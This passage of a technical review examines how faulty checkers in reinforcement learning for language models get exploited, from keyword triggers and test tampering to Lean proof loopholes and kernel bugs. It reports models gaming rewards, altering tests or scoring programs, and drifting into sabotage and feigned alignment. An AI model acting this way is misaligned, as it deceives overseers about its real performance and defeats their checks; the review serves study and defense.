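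A checker may also become less accurate as problems get harder. Gupta and Joshi describe a model judge without reference answers that rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% to the hardest quarter. In the example, if β, the share of correct attempts rejected, rises to 49%, the share of accepted attempts that are correct falls from 15% to 9% at a 1% pass rate.

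The recheck of accepted responses by Rao and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is relevant to this prediction. They grouped problems by how many attempts Qwen3-8B took to produce both a response that an answer-matching checker accepted and one that it rejected. Three mathematicians with doctorates then reviewed 100 accepted responses from each group, without knowing which group each response came from.

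| Attempts needed | Wrong, according to people | Wrong, according to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Wrong, according to Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The error rate rises with difficulty whether people or language models do the grading, as Bayes' rule predicts. The increase is smaller than in the example, probably because eight attempts are too few to reach problems with a pass rate near 1%. Both language models missed more than half of the errors that people found, so a developer who audits a dataset with such a model may think it has far fewer errors than it does.

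More attempts also make a model more likely to match a wrong reference answer. Rao and colleagues replaced the reference answers to 20% of their training problems with 0. Llama-3.1-8B produced the false answer for 4.3% of the altered problems with two attempts per problem, and for 28.1% with 16.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The 28% error rate in the easiest group is far higher than expected from the false-positive rates of rule-based answer checkers, probably because the review also counted a correct answer as wrong if the reasoning did not support it. In one response, the model had to compute 1/b, where b is the decimal part of √2. It got about 2.42, wrote several lines of gibberish and then gave 2.414, which the checker accepted.

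*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 131 such flaws from a small model into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was using a step without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, like canceling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. The paper calls another 21 "miracle steps" because the correct result appeared after reasoning that did not lead to it.

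Many of the miracle steps may come from memorized answers. When the team made the model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems where its solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those where its solutions had other flaws.

Stronger models make these errors less often. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. On these questions, GPT-5 used flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini did so in 12 of its 25. These rates are probably higher than normal because the questions were unusually prone to the problem.

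Yeadon and colleagues, who did not select questions this way, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Physicists and language models then looked for the first false step in each solution. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained an error. Reviewers often disagreed about where the first error was, but in 79% of cases they agreed on whether there was one.

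### Repairs and their costs

Since answer checkers rarely accept wrong answers, the usual fix is to recheck only the answers they reject. Huang and colleagues had a model with 1.5 billion parameters recheck the answers that the rules rejected. This recovered about 3% of the correct answers and kept the combined checker's precision above 98%. Training with the combined checker raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% and took 25.7% longer. According to Gupta and Joshi, TinyV, a model of the same size, brought a similar gain and added 6% to the time per training step. TinyV's own false-positive rate is unknown.

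Another approach is to use rules where they are reliable and a language model for everything else. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark of everyday tasks on a simulated smartphone. Its checker requires exact matches for fixed details such as identification numbers and uses a language model to judge free text. On 450 runs that people had labeled, 99% of the runs it accepted were successful, compared with 53% for a language model alone. It also accepted 95% of the successful runs, compared with 83% for the language model alone.

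Catching flawed reasoning requires a checker that reads the whole solution. Mang and colleagues trained a model to score each solution against a list of criteria written for that problem. Using these scores as the reward reduced miracle steps, where a solution jumps to the correct answer without deriving it, by 71%. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. But this method replaces a simple comparison of answers with a model's judgment, which can bring back the errors that model judges make.

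For code, developers can find weak tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per MBPP problem from an untrained model and recorded which ones passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. These cases predicted well which problems would later reward wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of these false positives.

A new test is useful only if the real fix passes it and the wrong fix fails it. Rajan found that running the test on both fixes is much more reliable than asking a model. In one trial, a model judge rated seven of eight vulnerable tasks as repaired by new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one. With both checks in place, a later version of the pipeline produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data. Looking for wrong fixes among the 873 SWE-smith patches cost only about $46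 in model fees.

Repairing tasks by hand takes far more work. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could still get a wrong patch past the tests on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

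## What happens to a model trained against a faulty checker

Audits of answer checkers and unit tests mostly measure errors on a fixed set of attempts. In reinforcement learning the attempts change, because the model learns from the checker's verdicts, including the wrong ones. Random errors give the model nothing consistent to learn, so they mainly slow training. But if a checker reliably accepts a particular kind of wrong attempt, the model can learn to produce it.

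### Random errors and the quantity J

Let α and β again be the checker's false-positive and false-negative rates, and suppose that errors occur at random. A correct attempt then earns an average reward of 1 − β and a wrong one earns α. The difference is

J = 1 − α − β.

A perfect checker has a J of 1. A checker that accepts 10% of wrong attempts and rejects 20% of correct ones has a J of 0.7, which is the difference between the average reward for correct attempts (0.8) and for wrong ones (0.1).

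If a share s of the attempts in a GRPO group is correct, the group's mean reward is α + sJ. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantage is therefore (1 − s)J for a correct attempt and −sJ for a wrong one. Both are J times their values with a perfect checker.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for p, the share of wrong attempts at a problem. In its simplest form it is

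dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is positive, wrong attempts die out. If it is zero, the checker accepts right and wrong attempts equally often and the model drifts. If it is negative, wrong attempts take over. As long as J is positive, noise changes only the speed of learning, and a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

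The team tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the test results at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
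| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction changes where the theory predicts. The runs were too short to show that noisy training eventually catches up, and all the noisy runs ended below the clean one. False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. The σ in the equation may explain this. At a pass rate of 13%, a checker that accepts 70% of wrong attempts produces far more varied rewards than one that rejects 70% of correct attempts. Dividing by the larger σ makes the first checker's updates less than half as big as the second's.

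The model may never catch up if training includes a KL penalty, which pulls it back toward a reference version. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, a model trained with this penalty settles at an accuracy that depends on J, however long training lasts.

Models can tolerate a lot of random noise in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) that reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without noise. The checker rewarded every wrong answer on the affected questions, so the model presumably learned from the other 60% and applied what it learned to all questions. Part of the rise may also come from learning the answer format, and Qwen models have gained on this benchmark even from random rewards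 (see "How much ability the loop adds").

Other models are less robust to wrong rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although J was 0.4. In another experiment in the survey, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That setup used a KL penalty and omitted GRPO's usual clipping. J determines the expected direction of learning but does not guarantee that a particular run is stable.

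### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors that follow a rule. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where the true answer is always known. Each run used a checker that was accurate except for one deliberate flaw. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems. Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%.

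| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
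| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models learned to avoid the formatting mark and then trained almost normally. They even adapted to a checker that rejected every correct answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive words that caused the language detector to make errors.

The two keywords had different effects because they came with different behavior. Models that learned to write "Certainly" put it in front of ordinary reasoning, which was still often correct, while those that learned to write "python" produced something resembling code and then made up its output.

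When a model makes four attempts at a problem with a 20% pass rate, all four are wrong 41% of the time. If one of those four contains the trigger keyword, the checker accepts only that one, and GRPO gives it an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, so the keyword becomes more common. Once nearly every response contains it, all of them earn the same reward and the model stops learning. By then the false-positive rate has risen from a low value to almost 100%, and J has fallen to about zero. The developer could not have predicted this from a J measured before training.

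Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the model already produced the trigger and on whether responses containing it were better or worse than average. Common triggers led to collapse when they appeared in worse responses, and to a plateau, where accuracy stops improving too early, when they appeared in better ones. Rare triggers that appeared in worse responses usually faded. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw triggered by that word did it no harm. The checker's error rate alone predicted the outcome poorly, since accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer was worse than accepting them on both sides, even though it let through fewer wrong answers at first.

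Language models used as judges have weaknesses similar to those of an artificial keyword rule. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the judge accepted stock opening phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

A model can also exploit a checker that tests too little. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of trains and has to find a rule for which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applies the proposed rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the right labels. A response can pass this check without containing a rule, by stating that train 0 goes east and train 1 does not.

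The team detects such responses by renaming the trains and checking again, since a real rule still works after the change and a list of names does not. GPT-5-mini produced no such lists at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 458 of the 498 cases came from the harder half of the puzzles. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 produced none.

These models differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning, so the team also trained two copies of one base model with different checkers. With the original checker, a gap between the measured reward and the reward under renaming appeared midway through training and kept growing. When the renaming check was used as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the checker caused the behavior, although it comes from one kind of puzzle.

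### Why natural errors sometimes do no harm

The flaws in ordinary test suites may be less dangerous. In a preregistered study, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP tasks, once with the original tests as the reward and once with EvalPlus's extra tests. The original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but the model trained with them was only 0.20 points worse on new tasks than the model trained with the extra tests. The analysis put the likely upper limit of that gap at 0.75 points.

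The share of accepted attempts that were false positives did not grow during training. The untrained model already made most of the characteristic mistakes that the weak tests let through, so training rewarded existing errors without teaching the model to find new ones. The model also had little exposure to false positives, which made up 8.8% of accepted attempts, and only about half of those were verifiably wrong. The study covers only short training runs and models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models might still learn to exploit such tests.

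*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) found clear damage in a different task. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request, and the researchers could compute exactly which of ten features had mattered. One flawed checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing extra features never lowers the score on this test, so the model learned to cite nearly everything. Its reward from the flawed checker reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871.

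Not every flaw had this effect. A checker that could not distinguish between closely related features did no clear harm, because it still ranked better explanations above worse ones. Before training, the team measured the chance that a checker would rank the worse of two explanations higher. It was 3% for that checker and 21% for the one the model exploited. The damage appeared again in repeat experiments, but its size differed.

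Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplications with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. In some runs each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others all the problems shared one. The checker's error rate was the same in every run.

If the checker wrongly accepts 11 as the answer to only one of the 64 problems, training on that problem makes the model more likely to answer 11, but training on the other 63 makes it less likely. The mistake becomes rarer because all the problems share the same parameters. If the checker accepts 11 for every problem, training on any of them makes the model more likely to answer 11. In the experiment, wrong answers fell from about 13% of accepted answers to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted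 wrong answer, but averaged 16% when all problems shared one. True accuracy was 97.4% with separate wrong answers and 84.0% with a shared one. The difference disappeared when each problem had separate parameters.

The 16% is an average over ten very different runs, one of which collapsed. Wrong answers became more common than before training at some learning rates but not at others. The more reliable finding is that sharing a wrong answer across more problems made it more common at every learning rate where training worked.

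This fits the larger experiments. A wrong program that passes a few weak tests is usually specific to one task. In the MBPP study, the task with the most lasting errors produced 55 verified wrong programs, all different. But a keyword, a list of labels or a padded explanation gets past the checker on almost every problem. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and the studies also differ in model size, task and length of training. In their setting, two fixes that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart, so developers should first fix the errors that a model repeats across problems.

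### Coding agents and the spread to other behavior

A coding agent may be able to access the checker itself. Helff and colleagues note reports of models that altered tests or interfered with the scoring program to pass without solving the task. An agent can also write code that handles only the cases in the visible tests. Both strategies work on many tasks, so training can amplify them.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, could change the program that evaluated it. The model ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts and solving only 1.2% of the problems. Its early attempts to cheat failed and became less common, then returned and succeeded. This happened most readily when the model earned few rewards for honest solutions. Seeing little cheating early in training is therefore weak evidence that the environment is safe.

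Learning to cheat in training can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its production models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and attempt sabotage while working as a coding agent.

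Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chats but not in agentic tasks. Three remedies worked better: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. A model told this still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior largely disappeared. This suggests that whether cheating leads to wider misbehavior depends on whether the model treats the cheating as a violation. Zhang points out that a model making honest mistakes that pass weak tests does not treat them as violations, so the result may not apply to such mistakes.

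### Which defenses have evidence behind them

Most of the results in this table come from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

| Defense | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the reward for known error rates | Gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics | Nobody has tested it on errors that the model can trigger |
| Use a stricter check | Renaming objects removed the shortcut that Helff and colleagues studied | Closes one loophole at a time |
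| Harden the environment that grades an agent | Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no loss of task success | Tested on finished agents, not during training |
| Retrain a model judge on responses that fooled it | Prevented all eight collapses | New attacks still succeeded 9% to 31% of the time |
| Penalize attempts whose internal activations resemble cheating | Phi-4-mini's cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9% | One small model and one exploit |
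| Alternate with a correct checker | Egashira and colleagues mostly prevented plateaus by using it every tenth step | Preventing collapse took every second step |
| Audit some accepted attempts | Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, raised accuracy from 2.2% to 95.2% | A simple task with accurate audits |

Correcting for noise uses the same arithmetic as J. Replacing each reward r with (r − α)/J gives correct attempts an average reward of 1 and wrong ones an average of 0. With an α of 10% and a J of 0.7, an accepted attempt counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel it, and it amplifies chance variation when J is small. A related correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the reference answers were the model's own common mistakes.

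Hidden tests make it harder for a model to write code that works only on specific test cases, but they help only if they cover what the visible tests miss. In Zhang's experiment, the extra tests removed the inflated reward but did little to improve the model's ability. Developers can also look for gaps in the checker before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the checker, or feeding it many generated responses to find wrong ones that it accepts.

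A monitor needs information from outside the checker to detect wrong attempts that the checker accepts. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases in which the checker gives identical verdicts, but every accepted attempt is right in the first case and some are wrong in the second. Training proceeds the same way in both, so no monitor that relies only on the verdicts and the training record can distinguish them. A person or a second model that reads the attempts can add the missing information, but may also miss errors. One detector in the survey did better when it compared ten attempts at once, yet it still caught few exploits that looked like ordinary code.

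The audits in the table supply this information directly. Moya and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to replace digits according to rules, using a checker that read only the last two digits of each answer. Each prompt contained a wrong answer whose last two digits were correct. With ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The team then audited a random quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to push the model away from the wrong ones without slowing the growth in acceptance. Accuracy reached 95.2%, or 97.2% when the team audited every accepted response.

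Early stopping helps only if accuracy improves before it declines. In a simpler simulation by the same team, when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, accuracy rose throughout the run. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell from the beginning. Finding the right moment to stop requires a trusted test that is separate from the reward.

### Filtering once and training continuously

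Rejection sampling for fine-tuning reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. The attempts come from a model that has not yet learned from the checker's mistakes. For a given problem, filtering keeps accepted exploits and accepted correct solutions in the same ratio as the model produced them. Developers can also inspect the dataset and delete bad examples before training. In continuous reinforcement learning, by contrast, each update changes the next batch of attempts, so a successful exploit becomes more common and earns more reward.

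This protection is weaker on hard problems, as it is for other false positives. If a model uses an exploit in 2% of its attempts at every problem, exploits make up about 4% of the accepted attempts on a problem it solves honestly half the time, but 67% on one it solves honestly 1% of the time. Fine-tuning on these accepted attempts can teach the model to use the exploit more widely, and expert iteration then samples new attempts from that model. The more often a developer repeats this loop, the closer the process comes to continuous reinforcement learning.

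A small amount of cheating in fine-tuning data can also lead a model to exploit its checker later. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which developers fine-tuned six models on data where 1.2% of the examples contained cheating. Two models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Using a correct check to remove the cheating examples before fine-tuning eliminated this inherited behavior.

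## What a proof accepted by Lean does and does not guarantee

Lean is the strictest checker in common use for training, but an accepted proof shows only that a formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in use. Concluding that the original problem is solved also means trusting the wording of the statement, the code around it, the permitted axioms, the software that compiles the file and reports the result, and the kernel, all of which have gone wrong in practice.

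### Statements that don't match the problem

In November 2026, Kevin Buzzard gave an example on the Xena blog that amounts to a definition marked `Prop`, which means it states a claim without proving it.

```lean
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 2 < n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0. A Lean version stated over ℕ without excluding 0 is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and so has no valid proof. The statement still compiles because Lean checks only that it is well formed.

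A strong prover can expose such mistakes by refuting the statement. When Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on open conjectures, it found short disproofs of several formal versions. One of these versions, of the Poincaré conjecture (a result about three-dimensional shapes), lacked a hypothesis. The collection's maintainers have since corrected most of these statements.

Other mistakes make a statement too easy. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) recounts that Aristotle's solution to Erdős problem 124 proved a weaker claim than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the trivial proof appeared.

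Careful human review doesn't catch every error in a formal statement. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people translated from research papers and then reviewed. An audit by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found translation mistakes in 11 of them. In seven other cases, the original research paper had left out an assumption, usually trivial, without which the theorem was false. The same source counts 511 merged corrections in Formal Conjectures, which holds 3,604 statements and was used to test h1.

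### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for common faults in Lean statements. Many faults come from Lean's arithmetic conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and division by zero gives 0. A translator might write that x − y + y = x for all natural numbers x and y. In Lean this is false when x is 2 and y is 3, because the left side is 3.

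The programs produced 4,833 findings in 13 versions of five benchmarks, which together contain 10,318 problems. Most findings are only warnings that a statement may be wrong, and the versions overlap, so these figures don't give an error rate. For 398 findings, the programs had a certificate that a computer can check, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other. More than half of these came from ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released, mostly because its files declared axioms. FormalMath, the largest benchmark, had 141 certified findings among 5,560 problems.

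The certified cases are a lower bound because these programs can't check whether a statement matches the original problem. Language models can look for mismatches but raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Two provers solved none of 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Once the statements were corrected, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, some statements were too weak, and repairing them lowered the provers' scores.

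A stricter test of a translation is to prove it equivalent to a trusted formal version, as AlphaProof's developers did. Sosso and colleagues found that this test rejects some valid translations. For the 80 problems in CLEVER with sound reference specifications, Claude wrote specifications that they counted as valid for 78, but it could prove only 65 equivalent to the reference. Most of the others reflected a different but reasonable reading of an ambiguous description. The test can also accept bad translations, because any two specifications that nothing can satisfy are equivalent.

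### The code around the statement

A short theorem can depend on a lot of other code. Buzzard cites a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a central open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib. A reader has to trust the definitions in those lines to know what the statement means. Buzzard has not yet met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups behind Axiom's classification theorem. He thinks the best evidence that this theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

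The file may also prove a different theorem from the one its readers expect. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who paired each paper's main theorem with the one in its Lean file would get dozens of wrong pairs.

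Lean's default settings can also hide errors. Lean may treat an undeclared symbol as a new variable, so a misspelled name can change a theorem without causing an error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning this feature off. They also advise against marking unsolved benchmark problems with `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, because Lean then adds the theorem to its known results, and a prover can cite it as a proof of itself. The keyword `proof_wanted` states a theorem without making it available for use.

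### Axioms and compiled code

Lean can list every axiom that a proof uses. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms. If a file adds an axiom that asserts the theorem, a proof can simply cite that axiom, but the axiom will appear in the list. An unfinished proof normally shows up there too, as an axiom called `sorryAx`.

Some proofs depend on more than the kernel. The tactic `native_decide` settles a claim by compiling it to machine code and running it, which is much faster than having the kernel do the calculation. The proof then also relies on the compiler being correct, which Lean records as an extra axiom.

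Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a text-handling function that gave one result in Lean's logic and another when compiled. The security company found it while testing a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. This contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, and the list of axioms showed that the proof relied on the compiler. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

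### A shortcut that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned

Training software can also misread Lean's output. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported that its 7-billion-parameter model had solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671-billion-parameter version had not, raising the combined total from 49 to 62. The smaller model often used functions for cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and the paper presented this as a skill the model had learned through reinforcement learning.

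The paper printed two of these proofs. Jiang (2025) started a discussion of the model, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, on the Lean community's forum on April 30, 2025. The next day, another user pointed out that both proofs relied on `apply?`, a tactic meant for people still writing a proof. It searches the library for a theorem that fits the goal, and if it finds none, it fills the gap with the same placeholder that `sorry` uses.

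Lean should have warned that the proofs were incomplete. Other users worked out within days why it hadn't, and Rute (2025) summarized their findings in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*. When `apply?` appeared together with a certain change of type level, which using cardinal numbers in a proof can cause, Lean 4.9.0 gave no warning and never passed the theorem to the kernel. DeepSeek's software counted these proofs as successful because Lean had reported no problem.

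Listing the theorem's axioms in Lean would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed. Rerunning the kernel on exported theorems would not have helped by itself, since there was no theorem to export.

Rute counted at least three affected proofs, two from PutnamBench and one from miniF2F. The miniF2F proof was in the validation half and was the only published miniF2F solution that used `apply?`, so the paper's test score was unaffected. The trick may have mattered more on harder problems. In the mode that used the trick, the small model was credited with solving 23 PutnamBench problems, including the 13 that its larger counterpart had missed. At least two of the 23 proofs were invalid, and the repeated use of cardinal numbers casts doubt on others.

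Lean's developers fixed the flaw, and *LeanTree* (2025), a tool for proof search, now bans `apply?` by default. However, Ren and colleagues' paper still describes the trick as a skill and gives the totals of 49 and 62. Lin and colleagues later credited the large model with 47 problems, not 49. The two known invalid PutnamBench proofs came from the small model, so they don't explain that change.

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) later found the small model still using `apply?` in the same way, on another Putnam problem. A search for the word `sorry` had missed the gap in the proof, but the list of axioms revealed it.

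### Bugs in the kernel

A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean checks it, which is how users write new tactics. A malicious program can run in the same process as the kernel and interfere with the data the kernel reads. *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) describes a bug of this kind, which Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

A more serious case followed three days later. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" made with AI assistance. The kernel accepted it, and the list of axioms contained nothing unusual.

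Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a kernel bug on July 28 and reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, according to *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026). Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of his report, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel had skipped a check on some complicated type definitions.

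The false proof also got past nanoda, an independently written checker. *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) explains that nanoda did not have the same bug. Kumar's proof exploited a second, unrelated bug in nanoda, which a separate report had recently revealed. Using two independent checkers therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, to construct a false proof that passes both. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, said that this would keep happening.

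Another bug soon turned up. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records that the official kernel, including version 4.33.0, accepted a faulty definition that led to a contradiction. Kernels that worked out the definition's consequences for themselves rejected it.

### Defenses and their costs

Two tools, SafeVerify and comparator, compare a proof with a trusted copy of the original statement and reject unfinished proofs and unapproved axioms. These checks catch a model that changes the theorem, adds an assumption or leaves a gap, and they would have caught the `apply?` shortcut.

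Comparator also guards against malicious submissions. It restricts the submitted file's access to the rest of the computer, exports the proof as plain text, and rebuilds and rechecks the proof from that text. Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, showed that SafeVerify accepted a false proof containing a malformed number in memory. Comparator rejected the proof because exporting the number as text turned it into an ordinary one. SafeVerify's maintainer released a fix within six hours.

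Exporting the proof does not help if the kernel mishandles valid-looking text, which is how the Collatz bug got through comparator. Lean's release notes therefore recommend outside kernels such as nanoda as an additional defense. Each extra kernel takes computing time and maintenance, and has its own bugs.

Strict rules also reject some correct proofs. A ban on `native_decide` excludes those that depend on long computations. SafeVerify banned a type of function that people legitimately use to write tactics, until its maintainer made the ban optional.

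Developers can reduce computation by running the strictest check only on proofs that the ordinary one has accepted. If a prover makes 8,000 attempts and Lean accepts 5%, only 400 need a second check.

None of these tools can check whether the trusted statement matches what its author meant. To practice reading statements, *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, suggests having a language model write a correct translation and one with a subtle error, then trying to tell them apart. Experts may still need time to find a flaw. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a bet that, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof will pass comparator and withstand at least 48 hours of expert attention before someone finds the flaw.

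### What these failures mean for training data

Wrong statements are by far the most common failure, and kernel bugs are the rarest. For training, it also matters whether the same trick works on many problems.

| Failure | Known frequency | Would a training loop amplify it? |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is false | Common, especially in machine translations | No, because it has no valid proof |
| The statement is too easy | Common, but hard to count | A little, or a lot if the model can change the statement |
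| The software accepts an unfinished proof | At least four proofs from one model | Yes, because the same tactic can close almost any goal |
| The proof uses a forbidden axiom or a compiler bug | No reliable count | Yes, if the reward ignores the list of axioms |
| The kernel accepts a false proof | Several bugs in 2026, but no known case in training | Yes, because one exploit can prove any statement |

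The flaw that makes a statement too easy is usually specific to that statement, so learning to prove it teaches the model little about cheating elsewhere. Contradictory hypotheses are a partial exception, because a model could learn to look for contradictions before attempting a proof. If the model can edit the statement, as in Leang and colleagues' early experiments, it can cheat the same way on every problem.

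The `apply?` shortcut was already a strategy of this sort. In each step of reinforcement learning, Ren and colleagues sampled 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems, or 8,192 in all. A trick used in one attempt in 1,000 would appear about eight times per step. If it produced the only accepted proof among the 32 for a theorem, GRPO would strongly reinforce it. Expert iteration, which the team also used, would have added the false proof to the training data.

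A kernel exploit would spread in the same way, but a model is much less likely to find one by chance. The Collatz proof needed a carefully engineered coincidence in the kernel's internal data. A prover that writes only ordinary tactics would almost never produce one, but an agent that can write arbitrary Lean programs and study the checker's source code might. Developers who train such agents have the most reason to use separate processes and a second kernel.

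Developers can recheck stored proofs whenever someone fixes a bug, and delete those that fail. If a model has already learned to exploit the bug, cleaning the dataset does not undo that training, and developers may have to retrain from an earlier version of the model.
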